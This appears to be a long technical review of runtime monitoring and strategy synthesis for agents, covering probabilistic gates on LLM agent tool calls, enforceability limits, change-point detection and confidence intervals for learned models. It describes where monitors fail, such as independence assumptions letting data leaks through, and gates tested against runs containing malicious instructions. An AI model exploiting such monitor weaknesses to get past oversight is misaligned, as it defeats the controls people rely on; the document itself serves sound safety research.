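All these monitors take the truth of each fact as given. That is reasonable for "the stove is on", but not for "this document contains personal data", which usually depends on a detector that makes mistakes. A simple monitor treats the fact as true if the detector's probability is above 50%, say, and as false otherwise. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the agent is about to send an outside service some text that draws on two earlier messages, and the detector puts the probability that each contains confidential information at 45% and 25% respectively. Both are below the cut-off, so the monitor allows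 the call. If the two events are independent, however, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%.

Assuming that detectors fail independently is risky. Suppose a company lets its agent send an email only if two detectors find no personal data in it, and each detector misses 10% of the emails that do contain some. If their failures are independent, 1% of such emails get past both. If both miss the same emails, 10% get past, and the second detector adds nothing. The separate failure rates don't show which case applies. If the limit on the combined miss rate is 5%, a monitor that assumes independence allows the email, while one that assumes the worst case blocks it.

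Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute the worst case over all possible correlations. For two facts, the rules are simple:

- the probability that both hold is at most the smaller of their probabilities;
- the probability that at least one holds is at most the sum of their probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger.

In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, adds file B, and sends the result to an outside firm. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if file B is sensitive. The probability of a leak from file A is at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding 0.2 for file B gives an upper bound of 30% on the total risk. If the three events were independent, the risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. A company that blocks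 any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would therefore block this one if it used the upper bound, but allow it if it assumed independence.

In a longer run, one fact can affect several later steps, so the monitor has to evaluate all the facts together. An exact calculation assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts, and 40 facts have over a trillion combinations. The faster method keeps only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, or 820 numbers for 40 facts. It then searches for the values that make a violation most likely and are consistent with the known probabilities and each tool's rules.

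The bound is sound because every real combination of correlations corresponds to some set of these numbers, and the search covers all such sets. Its maximum therefore can't be lower than the true worst case. It may be higher, since some sets match no real situation, and the monitor may then block a call unnecessarily. If the bound is within the limit, the true risk is too, provided that the input probabilities and tool descriptions are correct.

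On two benchmarks of agents that run commands and call tools, the calculation took an average of 221 and 303 milliseconds, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for an earlier sound method. At all three risk limits tested, the new method blocked every run whose worst-case risk was above the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked between 60% and 92% of them. However, Solko-Breslin and colleagues chose the detector probabilities at random. They also left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because they could not compute the exact answer.

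The bound also becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files and each is sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% under independence. A monitor using this bound would eventually block everything unless someone could supply information about the correlations between files. Engineers must also describe each tool's effects in advance, which they can do for copying a file but not for a script the agent has just written.

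### What a gate can and cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies any monitor of this kind, which Ray calls a gate, could enforce. The gate has access to the actions taken so far, the proposed call and a fixed set of predicates, and decides before the call takes effect. To enforce a policy, it must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that complies.

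If the predicates are always correct, a gate can enforce a policy exactly when two conditions hold. The policy must be a safety property, meaning that every violation is complete at some definite moment, and the gate must store enough information to distinguish histories that contain a violation from those that don't. The gate then blocks exactly those calls that would complete a violation. For example, a gate on an assistant that handles email and payments could enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

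A gate that can only allow or block tool calls cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. A gate could enforce a stricter rule, that one of the next ten actions must be a confirmation, by allowing nine other actions and then blocking everything except a confirmation, but the agent could still stop acting before it sends one. Reactive synthesis can guarantee that something eventually happens because the synthesised strategy chooses the agent's actions.

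The theorem does not apply when a predicate depends on a fallible judge, such as a language model that looks for personal data. Ray proves that, for any given judge and rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked calls that no method using the same information can beat. A designer can use examples of known violations to set the judge's threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a target. This guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the examples, and the only threshold that meets the target may be one that blocks every call.

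At a target of 5%, that happened with all 23 judges Ray tested, because the sample was small. The test set contained 35 violations, half of which were used to set the threshold, and even a perfect record on 18 examples supports a guarantee of only 1 in 19, or 5.3%. At a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate. After a first block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Designers therefore can't tell from ungated runs how well a gate will work, and have to test the agent with the gate on. In 949 runs that contained malicious instructions, one strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

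A policy rule that can never be broken is probably a mistake, so anyone writing a long policy would like a program that finds such rules. Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the policy language includes two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can do it if counters only go up and rules compare each counter only with fixed limits. Policies restricted in this way can still express spending caps and "authenticate before access".

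### Who chooses the next action

Most of these systems check the agent's chosen action, then allow it, block it or raise an alarm. They don't synthesise the next action. StockPriceViewer's synthesiser returned a complete strategy for dealing with failed requests, but a blocked language-model agent usually gets only an explanation and has to choose another action itself.

When a proposed call breaks the policy, Agent-C makes the model generate another, until one complies or it runs out of retries. With models whose internals are accessible, it can go back to the exact word or argument that caused the problem. With commercial models, it has to request the whole call again. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, policy compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to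 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

The language model still generates every candidate call, and the solver only accepts or rejects it. An accepted call breaks no rule now, but it may leave the agent unable to finish its task. Yang and Holvoet's robot component had the same weakness.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no system that responds to a violation by generating a new sequence of actions that satisfies the policy. Apart from Agent-C, which replaces single calls, the systems block or abort. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The survey gives this result its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in one domain. Seven of the nine main claims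 it assesses receive that rating.

Synthesising a whole plan would require a formal model of the task, which language models cannot yet reliably produce. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated task descriptions into a standard planning language. Its translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. If the translation is wrong, a model checker can approve a dangerous plan.

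The plans are also long. The verified systems in the survey handle between 5 and 30 actions. Fixing a bug in a real software project may take hundreds, and none of the 38 studies demonstrates model checking at that scale.

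## How a system detects that a decision is due

A tool call itself marks a decision point, but a robot halfway along a corridor, or an application whose usual data provider is slowing down, gets no such signal. Its designers have to choose a trigger, and every common trigger misses some decision points.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval has passed | underwater vehicle, every five seconds | events between two invocations |
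| The agent reaches a decision state | online shield in SNAKE | changes while the agent is under way |
| A sensor reports an obstacle | small robot with a laser scanner | dangers the sensor cannot register |
| The updated model breaks a requirement | medical assistance | better options, and changes too recent to affect the estimates |
| An environment assumption seems to have failed | bus arbiter, vacuum robot | changes that no written assumption covers |
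| The agent is about to act | language-model agents | harm from failing to act |

The simplest method is to check at fixed intervals. Gerasimou describes an underwater vehicle that uses several sensors to measure a property of the sea, such as salinity, while a controller chooses the vehicle's speed and which sensors to switch on. The controller repeats its analysis at regular intervals, such as every five seconds, or when a sensor's measurement rate changes. With a five-second interval alone, a change goes undetected for two and a half seconds on average, and a brief fault may be missed. Many checks will also find nothing new. But a timer triggers the analysis whether or not a change has been detected, so it is a useful backup when other triggers fail.

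A system that checks only at decision states can miss changes that happen between them. At the junction, for example, somebody could stack the boxes just after the robot has entered the corridor. The shield in SNAKE partly addresses this problem by recomputing its risks whenever the other snake makes a decision. Checks that run before each action can miss a danger that grows after the agent stops acting, as when a household agent puts water on to boil and then calls no further tool.

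A trigger that fires only when a requirement is no longer met also misses improvements in the environment. Suppose the robot uses the door because of the boxes, and somebody then clears the corridor. The door still meets the requirement, so nothing prompts the robot to return to the corridor, although it is the better route again.

In a design that Gerasimou develops later in the same thesis, a small function checks whether each new sensor reading has changed enough to justify an analysis. Engineers have to write this function for each application, and it is easy to get wrong. If it compares each reading with the previous one, a sensor can slow down a lot in small steps without triggering an analysis. The function should instead compare each reading with the value used in the last analysis.

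### Detecting a violation and predicting one

In the medical-assistance system, patients can request an alarm, and the same service handles both these alarms and those that follow an analysis. If an alarm requested by a patient fails, the system raises its estimate of the service's failure rate, and the updated model may then break the limit on failed alarms after an analysis. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation because the observation came from an unrelated operation. They would call the violation detected if the failed alarm had followed an abnormal analysis result.

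The computation is the same in both cases. Even a detected violation is an estimate, because a single failed alarm cannot show that a probability exceeds 0.005. Prediction helps mainly by supplying more evidence. Out of 1,000 analyses, only about 120 lead to an alarm, and at a failure rate of 4% about five of those alarms fail, so a system that learned only from these would learn slowly.

The prediction assumes that the service fails equally often for both kinds of alarm, since the model contains only one failure rate. If patients' alarms travelled over a worse network, their failures would make the system replace a service that works well enough for alarms raised after an analysis.

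### How long an average can hide a change

Any trigger that relies on estimates needs several observations before it can fire. Ujma's monitor queries each stock-price provider every second and averages the response times over five minutes. In the phone trial, the four providers answered in 100, 200, 600 and 700 milliseconds. Suppose the fastest suddenly slows to 700. After t seconds, the five-minute window contains t slow samples and 300 − t fast ones, so the average in milliseconds is

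(100 × (300 − t) + 700 × t) / 300 = 100 + 2t

This exceeds the next-best provider's 200 milliseconds only after 50 seconds. Until then, the application keeps using a provider that takes three and a half times as long as the alternative.

In general, the delay is the window length multiplied by the gap to the alternative and divided by the size of the jump, so smaller jumps take longer to show. If the provider slowed to 250 milliseconds, the average would take 200 seconds to pass 200 milliseconds. These figures also assume a moving average that the synthesiser can read at any time. If the monitor reported one average for each five-minute block, a jump shortly before the end of a block could go unnoticed for nearly six minutes.

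A one-minute window would cut the delay from 50 seconds to 10, but it would also react to brief disturbances. If the provider slows to 700 milliseconds for only 15 seconds, the five-minute average peaks at 130 milliseconds and the application correctly doesn't switch. The one-minute average peaks at 250 milliseconds, so the application switches to the slower provider and stays there for about 50 seconds after the fast one has recovered. Short windows are also noisier, because the random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. A window one-fifth as long has about 2.2 times the error.

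### Estimating when the change happened

Change-point detection treats this trade-off as a statistical problem. It estimates when a change happened and discards the data from before it, whereas a moving average drops data at a fixed age. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to models that give each probability as a range because its exact value is unknown.

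Their method begins with a cheap check. It uses a Bayesian estimator with a prior guess p₀. If an event has occurred k times in n observations, the estimate is

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

where n₀ is the number of imaginary observations that the prior guess counts for. Zhao and colleagues let p₀ range from 0.2 to 0.4 and n₀ from 10 to 300, and keep the lowest and highest estimates that result. After 1,000 observations with a frequency of 0.3, the estimates range from 0.277 to 0.323. With a frequency of 0.5, which lies outside the prior range, they run from 0.431 to 0.499. The second range is wider because the lower estimate still gives the mistaken prior the weight of 300 observations, while the upper one gives it the weight of only 10.

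The range normally narrows as data accumulate, so any widening suggests that something has changed. Checking for widening takes the same short time however much data the system has gathered, and the system runs a slower analysis only when the range widens. For each possible moment of change, that analysis calculates how well the data fit one frequency before it and another after it. It then estimates when the change happened and a new range for the probability, and corrects the estimates made since the change.

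Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated events with an initial probability of 0.3:

| Change in the probability | Observation that triggers the analysis | Estimated time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| to 0.7 at observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| to 0.5 at observation 500 | 976 | 492 |
| to 0.4 at observation 500 | none | none |
| to 0.7 at observation 100 | 131 | 93 |
| to 0.7 at 500, back to 0.3 at 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
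| to 0.7 at 500, back to 0.3 at 600 | none | none |
| gradually to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |

The method dates sudden changes accurately but is slow to detect them, because its lightweight check still depends on an average, here over all the data so far. The check fires roughly when the overall frequency passes 0.4, the top of the prior range. In the first scenario, the expected frequency k observations after the change is (150 + 0.7k) / (500 + k), which passes 0.4 when k is 167. The simulated run took 190 observations. For the change to 0.5, the same calculation gives 500, and the run took 476. After a change to 0.4, the frequency approaches 0.4 and can pass it only by chance.

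The delay also grows with the number of observations made before the change. If the probability in the first scenario had changed after 5,000 observations, the check would have needed about 1,670 more to detect the change.

Engineers can make the check more sensitive. With a window of the latest 500 observations, it detected the change to 0.4 at observation 924. With a narrower and weaker prior, it detected the short-lived change to 0.7 but missed the recovery. When Zhao and colleagues combined the two settings on data whose probability never changed, they got four false alarms. These did little harm, because the estimated range nearly always contained the true value and each analysis took less than a second. False alarms would do more harm if each one started a long synthesis.

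They also tried the method on a model of an underwater vehicle that must make at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels. At 300 seconds, its sensor slowed from six measurements a second to two. The analysis started at 358 seconds and estimated that the fault occurred at 299 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle would have covered 116 metres in the 58 seconds between the fault and the analysis, making at most 10 measurements per 10 metres. The controller can use the estimated fault time to identify which stretch to survey again.

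This delay adds to the controller's response time. Gerasimou's controller for a similar vehicle sets the speed to zero if it finds no suitable configuration within ten seconds, but the ten seconds start only after the monitor reports the change.

A purely statistical trigger also doesn't measure how much a change matters. The medical system breaks its requirement if the alarm service's failure rate rises from 4% to 4.2%, but with a prior range of 3% to 5%, the trigger would probably never detect that rise. So the system has to test its requirements against the current estimates too, even when it has detected no change-point.

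### Assumptions that no observation can refute

The arbiter's assumption that nobody ever locks the bus is easy to monitor, since a single lock refutes it. An ordinary monitor can never confirm or refute "the door always eventually opens", because whatever the door has done so far, it may still open again or jam for good. The monitor therefore never starts an invocation. Engineers can replace the assumption with a deadline, such as "the door opens at least once every ten minutes", which a single longer wait refutes. But someone has to know the right deadline, and a door that opens every eleven minutes would count as broken.

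The monitor that Krishna and colleagues built for their adaptive strategies gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The score w starts at 1, and the monitor also keeps a decay rate α:

- at each step when the door is open, it resets w to 1 and multiplies α by λ, a fixed number between 0 and 1;
- at each step when the door is shut, it multiplies w by 1 − α.

Suppose α starts at 0.2 and λ is 0.5. If the door is shut for the first five steps, the score falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Each time the monitor detects that the door is open, α halves, so later shut steps lower the score less. After three such detections, α is 0.025, and five shut steps lower the score only to 0.88.

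The score converges to the right answer if, as before, the waits between openings are at most some fixed number of steps, n. After k sightings, the score never falls below (1 − λᵏα₀)ⁿ, where α₀ is the initial decay rate. This bound approaches 1 as k grows. If the door stops opening, α no longer changes, so the score shrinks by the same factor at every step and approaches 0. Krishna and colleagues also prove that the score still converges if the waits grow over time, provided they grow more slowly than exponentially.

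However, this tolerance makes the monitor slow to detect a late failure. With the same settings, if the door jams after the monitor has recorded it open at ten steps, the score takes about 5,700 steps to fall to 0.33. A larger λ delays the problem but does not remove it. The score also depends on the designer's choice of α₀ and λ, so it is not a calibrated probability, and any threshold for starting an invocation would be somewhat arbitrary. The adaptive strategies need no threshold because they use the scores only to weight the random draw at each move.

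### Triggering too often, and preparing early

Frequent triggers use computing time, and they can also make an agent lose, as in the coin-matching game of Krishna and colleagues. In each round, the agent shows heads or tails. Its opponent sees this and then shows a side or sits the round out. The agent must match on heads infinitely often and on tails infinitely often, provided the opponent keeps showing both sides. It can do so by staying on heads until the opponent shows heads, then staying on tails until the opponent shows tails, and repeating this. If it keeps changing sides before it gets a match, a hostile opponent can show the opposite side every time. The opponent then keeps showing both sides, as the assumption requires, but the agent never gets a match.

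Krishna and colleagues prove that even if an agent draws a new strategy at every move, stretches of any given length under a single strategy keep recurring with probability 1, so the agent repeatedly gets long enough to make progress.

A new strategy may also arrive too late to be useful. For versions of the stock-price game that allow many retries, synthesis can take several minutes, and the measured values may change in the meantime. Ujma found that providers often dropped out for a few seconds. By the time the synthesiser has found a strategy that avoids the missing provider, the provider may be back, and the application needs yet another strategy. A physical agent also has to reconfigure itself at each switch. Gerasimou's vehicle has to turn on the sensors it now needs, turn off the others and then adjust its speed. A designer can require a new strategy to beat the old one by some margin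 before the agent switches, but the agent will then ignore small, real improvements.

Some of this work can begin before the decision is due. Ujma suggests computing strategies for several portfolio sizes in advance, in case the user of the stock-price application adds or removes stocks. Gerasimou uses idle processor time to verify models close to the current one and stores the results. To measure how close two models are, the method divides the change in each sensor's rate by that sensor's range of possible rates, and takes the largest result. In one example, two sensors make five and nine measurements a second, and the method prepares for changes of up to 1% of each sensor's range.

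This works well for gradual drift, but a sudden fault takes the vehicle far outside the prepared region. If a sensor's rate can range from 0 to 10 measurements a second, a fall from 6 to 2 is a change of 40% of that range. Preparing for every combination of changes that large would take far more computation. A designer could add the complete failure of each single sensor to the list by hand, which adds only one case per sensor, but partial faults and simultaneous failures would still need a new analysis when they occur.

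## Whether the rebuilt model is true

Once a trigger fires, the system rebuilds its formal model, and anything it then proves applies to that model. At the junction, the guarantee was 0.9604, but the true figure was only 0.882 once there were boxes in the corridor. How far the proof can be trusted therefore depends on how the system updates the model, and most systems update only part of it.

| Part of the model | Example at the junction | Systems that update it while running |
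|---|---|---|
| Current state | the robot has reached mid-corridor | LISA, the shield in SNAKE, ProbGuard, steerable needle |
| Transition probabilities | the second segment now succeeds 90% of the time | medical assistance, StockPriceViewer, AgentGuard |
| Structure | somebody has opened a new doorway | steerable needle; small robot, within its fixed tree |

Gerasimou's thesis also covers structural changes, but these are changes a system makes to its own software, not new structure it discovers in the world.

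Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list many sources of error in such models. One easily overlooked source is the system's own adaptation. When the medical system switches to another alarm service, its record of the old service's failures does not apply to the new one. The record may also go out of date because an outside provider changes a service without telling anyone.

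More data can correct a wrong probability but not always a wrong structure. If ProbGuard's expert wrongly rules out a move, the learned chain gives that move zero probability however often it occurs. A monitor could raise an alarm when it observes an excluded move, but this gives no warning before the move first occurs.

### Learning a probability from counts

The medical system uses the same Bayesian estimate as the change-point detector of Zhao and colleagues. After k failures in n calls, it estimates the failure rate as (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n), where p₀ is the prior guess and n₀ is the weight given to that guess. When n₀ is large, the estimate changes slowly. Suppose the prior guess for the alarm service is 4%, and then 5 of the next 25 calls fail. If the true rate were 4%, five or more failures in 25 calls would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

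| Weight of the prior guess | New estimate | Above the critical 4.17%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 15.4% | yes |
| 100 calls | 7.2% | yes |
| 1,000 calls | 4.39% | yes |
| 10,000 calls | 4.04% | no |

Old data slow the estimate's response to change, as a strong prior does. If the system has recorded 10,000 real calls with a 4% failure rate and the rate then doubles to 8%, the estimate takes about 450 more calls, including about 36 failures, to pass 4.17%. ProbGuard's formula is also a Bayesian estimate, but with a very weak prior. It adds 1 to the count of every allowed move, which is equivalent to guessing that all allowed moves are equally likely and giving that guess the weight of one observation per move.

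A system can respond faster by discounting old data. If it multiplies all its counts by 0.999 before adding each new call, the total never exceeds 1,000, and the same doubling shows after about 45 calls. But the estimate rests on much less data, which matters a great deal when the requirement is tight.

### How many observations a verdict needs

Four failures in 100 calls give the same estimated failure rate as 4,000 in 100,000, 0.04, but they are much weaker evidence. Statisticians usually express this difference with a 95% confidence interval, computed by a method whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. For four failures in 100 calls, the interval for x, the alarm service's failure rate, runs from about 0.011 to 0.099. With y fixed at 0.0015, the formula P₁ = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x then gives a range from 0.0013 to 0.012. The limit of 0.005 is well inside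 that range, so the data don't show whether the system meets its requirement. A system that uses only the estimate of 0.04 would compute P₁ as 0.0048 and report that it meets the requirement.

For large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n) on either side of an estimate x, where n is the number of observations. Separating 0.04 from the critical value of 0.0417 requires a margin below 0.00173, which takes roughly 49,000 observations. Even then, the system would reach a verdict only about half the time, because the observed frequency also varies by chance. It needs about 100,000 observations for an 80% chance of a verdict.

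Nearly all of this is because the limit is so close. If the requirement allowed 0.006 instead of 0.005, about 1,500 observations would be enough. An engineer who wants a running system to be able to verify a requirement should therefore choose services that meet it with a comfortable margin.

If the system sends 500 alarms a day, 49,000 observations take more than three months, and x may change in that time. Suppose x is 3% for the first 25,000 alarms and 5% for the next 25,000. The overall frequency is 4%, the interval ends just below the critical value, and the system concludes with 95% confidence that P₁ is under 0.005. But at the present rate of 5%, P₁ is 0.006. The large sample narrowed the interval around an average that no longer describes the service.

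Discounting doesn't solve this, because with the factor of 0.999 the margin never falls below about 0.0086, five times the gap the system has to resolve. An estimator that discounts old data fast enough to follow the change cannot determine whether a requirement this close to its limit is met.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the verdict

*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) presents FACT, a tool that can at least report when the data are insufficient. A model checker first derives a formula for the property, as for P₁. FACT then computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability in the formula and finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take within those intervals. If the limit lies between these two values, the result is inconclusive, and the engineers need more observations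 or a different design.

The running example for the tool FACT is a web application that must answer at least 2% of requests without using its web server or file server. Multiplying two frequencies, 3,174 out of 5,884 and 187 out of 3,174, gives an estimate of 3.2%. FACT's first interval runs from 1.95% to 4.61%, so it doesn't settle whether the true value is at least 2%. The tool then tries different ways of dividing the permitted 5% error between the two frequencies. This narrows the interval to between 2.08% and 4.49%, which is enough to conclude that the application meets the requirement.

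These intervals are wider than they need to be. The paper's formula multiplies the standard error by z, which is about 2.24 here, but the published numbers match multiplying by z², or 5. With the formula as printed, the interval runs from 0.026 to 0.038 and settles the question at once. The mistake is conservative, since wider intervals can only make FACT's result inconclusive, but the paper probably overstates how much data its method needs.

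The comparison with plain estimates is still instructive. In a second case study, engineers choose how often the nodes of a wireless sensor network communicate, subject to limits on energy use. From 1,000 observations, the plain estimate suggests that any period from 6 to 20 seconds is acceptable, while FACT's 99% interval supports only 8 to 14 seconds. (With the printed formula, the upper end would be about 17.)

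FACT assumes that the structure of the Markov chain is right, that its probabilities stay constant, and that somebody counted the transitions over a fixed period. It can also handle rare events poorly, and these are often the dangerous ones. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports intervals that did not widen as the confidence level rose, and suggests that FACT's optimiser could not handle such small probabilities.

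### Checking again and again

A running system recomputes its intervals as data arrive and acts as soon as the verdict is clear, which invalidates the guarantee because it assumes a fixed observation period. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Suppose x is exactly at the critical value and the system computes a new 95% interval after every call. With probability 1, chance fluctuations will at some point push the whole interval to one side of that value, and the system will report an unjustified verdict. Even ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one wrong interval from 5% to about 19%.

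Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from samples. Dividing the permitted error among the checks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the next and so on, corrects the mistake but makes the later intervals very wide. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value at every moment. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

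That is a large saving, but the tool samples a system that it can reset to its starting state at any time, and it deliberately explores unsafe states. This is possible in a simulator, but not with an agent at work, such as a robot in a hospital corridor.

The method also requires information about which moves are possible. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises for a robot that might, very rarely, get stuck permanently. Without a list of possible moves, the engineers have to supply a lower limit on the probability of any move that can occur. If that limit is 0.001, they can rule out a move with 95% confidence after about 3,000 attempts in which it never occurs. But if the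 robot gets stuck once in 100,000 trips, the limit is too high and the guarantee is invalid.

### Strategies for the worst plausible probabilities

Confidence intervals can also guide the choice of strategy. An interval MDP gives each move a lower and an upper bound on its probability, and a robust strategy does as well as possible against the least favourable probabilities within those bounds. The value of a state becomes

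V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′),

where P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the bounds allow. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both implement this calculation.

At the junction, suppose 3,800 of 4,000 trips through the door have succeeded, and 98 of 100 crossings of each corridor segment. The estimates favour the corridor, at 0.9604 against 0.95. But the 95% interval for the door starts at about 0.943, while those for the segments start at about 0.930, which leaves only 0.930 × 0.930 = 0.865 guaranteed for the corridor. A robust strategy takes the door and meets the requirement of 0.94. (All three intervals hold together with a probability of only about 86%. Raising this to 95% lowers the door's bound to 0.941, which is still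 enough.)

The robust choice is sensible if the robot must meet its requirement today. However, a robot that always takes the door never learns more about the corridor, so Brorholt and colleagues let their agent occasionally ignore its shield.

Robust strategies can also be needlessly cautious, because the worst case may combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose a stack of boxes stands in one of the two corridor segments, and the robot doesn't know which. An interval MDP gives each segment a success probability between 0.90 and 0.98, so the worst case for the whole corridor is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. But one segment is always clear, so the robot gets through with probability 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882.

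*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) avoids this by listing the possible environments separately and searching for one strategy that meets a threshold in all of them. The agent cannot observe which environment it is in, so the strategy must prescribe the same actions in each. In the paper's example, a beetle on a small grid has to reach a target from any of three starting cells, and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. This approach can represent dependencies that intervals lose. However, the search is harder, since in the worst case the solver may have to consider every strategy or every environment, and someone must first list the right environments.

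*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) compares two ways of learning the bounds. One produces intervals with a formal guarantee of accuracy. The other adjusts its intervals in proportion to new data and has no such guarantee, but the paper recommends it for environments that may change. The strategies computed from the learned models were conservative, and their predicted performance was reliable.

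### Sample sizes for learned Markov chains

For a Markov chain learned from recorded runs, engineers can ask in advance how many runs they need. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's answer differs from the true probability by at most ε. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a page from the documentation of the model checker UPPAAL, gives a simple rule for estimating one probability from independent runs:

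N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 185. Halving ε multiplies the number of runs by four.

Wang and colleagues report that, at these same settings, ProbGuard would need between 185 and 1,016 runs per driving scenario to guarantee the one probability that the monitor checks. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household agent, and an impractical number for the car.

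The car is harder because it stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of its steps, so the result depends on the tiny probabilities of leaving that state. Suppose that at each step it moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.00001, moves to a safe final state with probability 0.00009, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of ending in the unsafe state is then 0.1. Overestimating the first probability by only 0.00001 raises the result to 0.18.

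ProbGuard learns each chain from 30 runs, which by UPPAAL's rule determine a probability only to within about 0.25. A learned chain can be somewhat more accurate than that because it combines the moves from all the runs. Wang and colleagues present their experiments as a test of whether the warnings are useful in practice. Even a certified chain would leave many decisions open. With ε = 0.1 and an estimate of 0.86, the true value could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, so it could fall on either side of a threshold of 0.9.

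The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves in deployment as it did in the recorded runs. A language-model agent may behave differently because its developer may update the model and because ProbGuard's warnings are meant to change what the agent does next.

### What the model leaves out

Sample-size guarantees measure the error in a model's probabilities, assuming that its states are adequate. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate choice of predicates. In their stove example, the only thing the chain records about time is whether the agent has been away for more than ten minutes, so an agent that left the kitchen five seconds ago is in the same abstract state as one that left nine and a half minutes ago. ProbGuard assigns both the same probability of staying safe, although the second has almost no time left to return. More runs would only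 give a more precise average over the two situations. A countdown, like the one in ProbGuard's traffic-law monitors, would separate them but require more states and more data for each.

Designers can also widen the model's bounds to cover what it leaves out. When an abstract state stands for a region of positions, the probability of each move varies within the region. An interval MDP can use the lowest and highest values as its bounds, so that a proof holds for every position. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* uses interval MDPs as abstractions of continuous systems, and Kueffner and colleagues point out that widening a learned model's bounds in the same way can account for abstraction error. This is sound if the designers can bound the variation, but large regions give wide intervals and weak guarantees.

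The small robot's laser scan is a snapshot that records where surfaces are but not how they are moving, so a person walking towards the robot looks the same as a pillar. The scan also covers only a single plane, so it may miss a low step or the edge of a table. If the step is missing from the model, a proof that the path is clear may not hold in the real room.

When a model does include a fact the agent cannot observe, the agent can plan with a probability for it. Such a model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the agent's current probabilities over the hidden states are its belief. Suppose the robot at the junction cannot see whether the corridor contains boxes, and believes with probability b that it does. Taking the corridor then succeeds with probability 0.882b + 0.9604(1 − b), which exceeds the door's 0.95 only if b is below about 0.13. If the robot could look into the corridor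 first, synthesis would also have to determine whether looking is worth the time.

The belief is an estimate that depends on how often people leave boxes there and how reliable the robot's observations are. If those probabilities are also uncertain, the robot needs a strategy that works for every plausible value without seeing the true state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats this problem as a game in which the agent sees only part of the state.

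## Whether the answer arrives in time

A model that allows for unknown probabilities or unseen boxes gives a more trustworthy guarantee, but it usually takes longer to solve, and the robot keeps moving towards the junction in the meantime. The new strategy must be in place before the decision is due:

detection + model construction + solving + handover ≤ time from the change to the decision

It must also arrive while the measurements behind it still hold:

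model construction + solving + handover < time for which the measurements stay accurate

Suppose somebody stacks boxes in the corridor eight seconds before the robot reaches the junction. If detection takes two seconds, construction three, and solving and handover one each, the robot has a second to spare. But if people move the boxes about every four seconds, the strategy will be for an arrangement that probably no longer exists. Speeding up a single stage may not help much. In the driving simulation that used SPIN, checking took only 20 milliseconds of a three-second delay.

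### Why models grow so quickly

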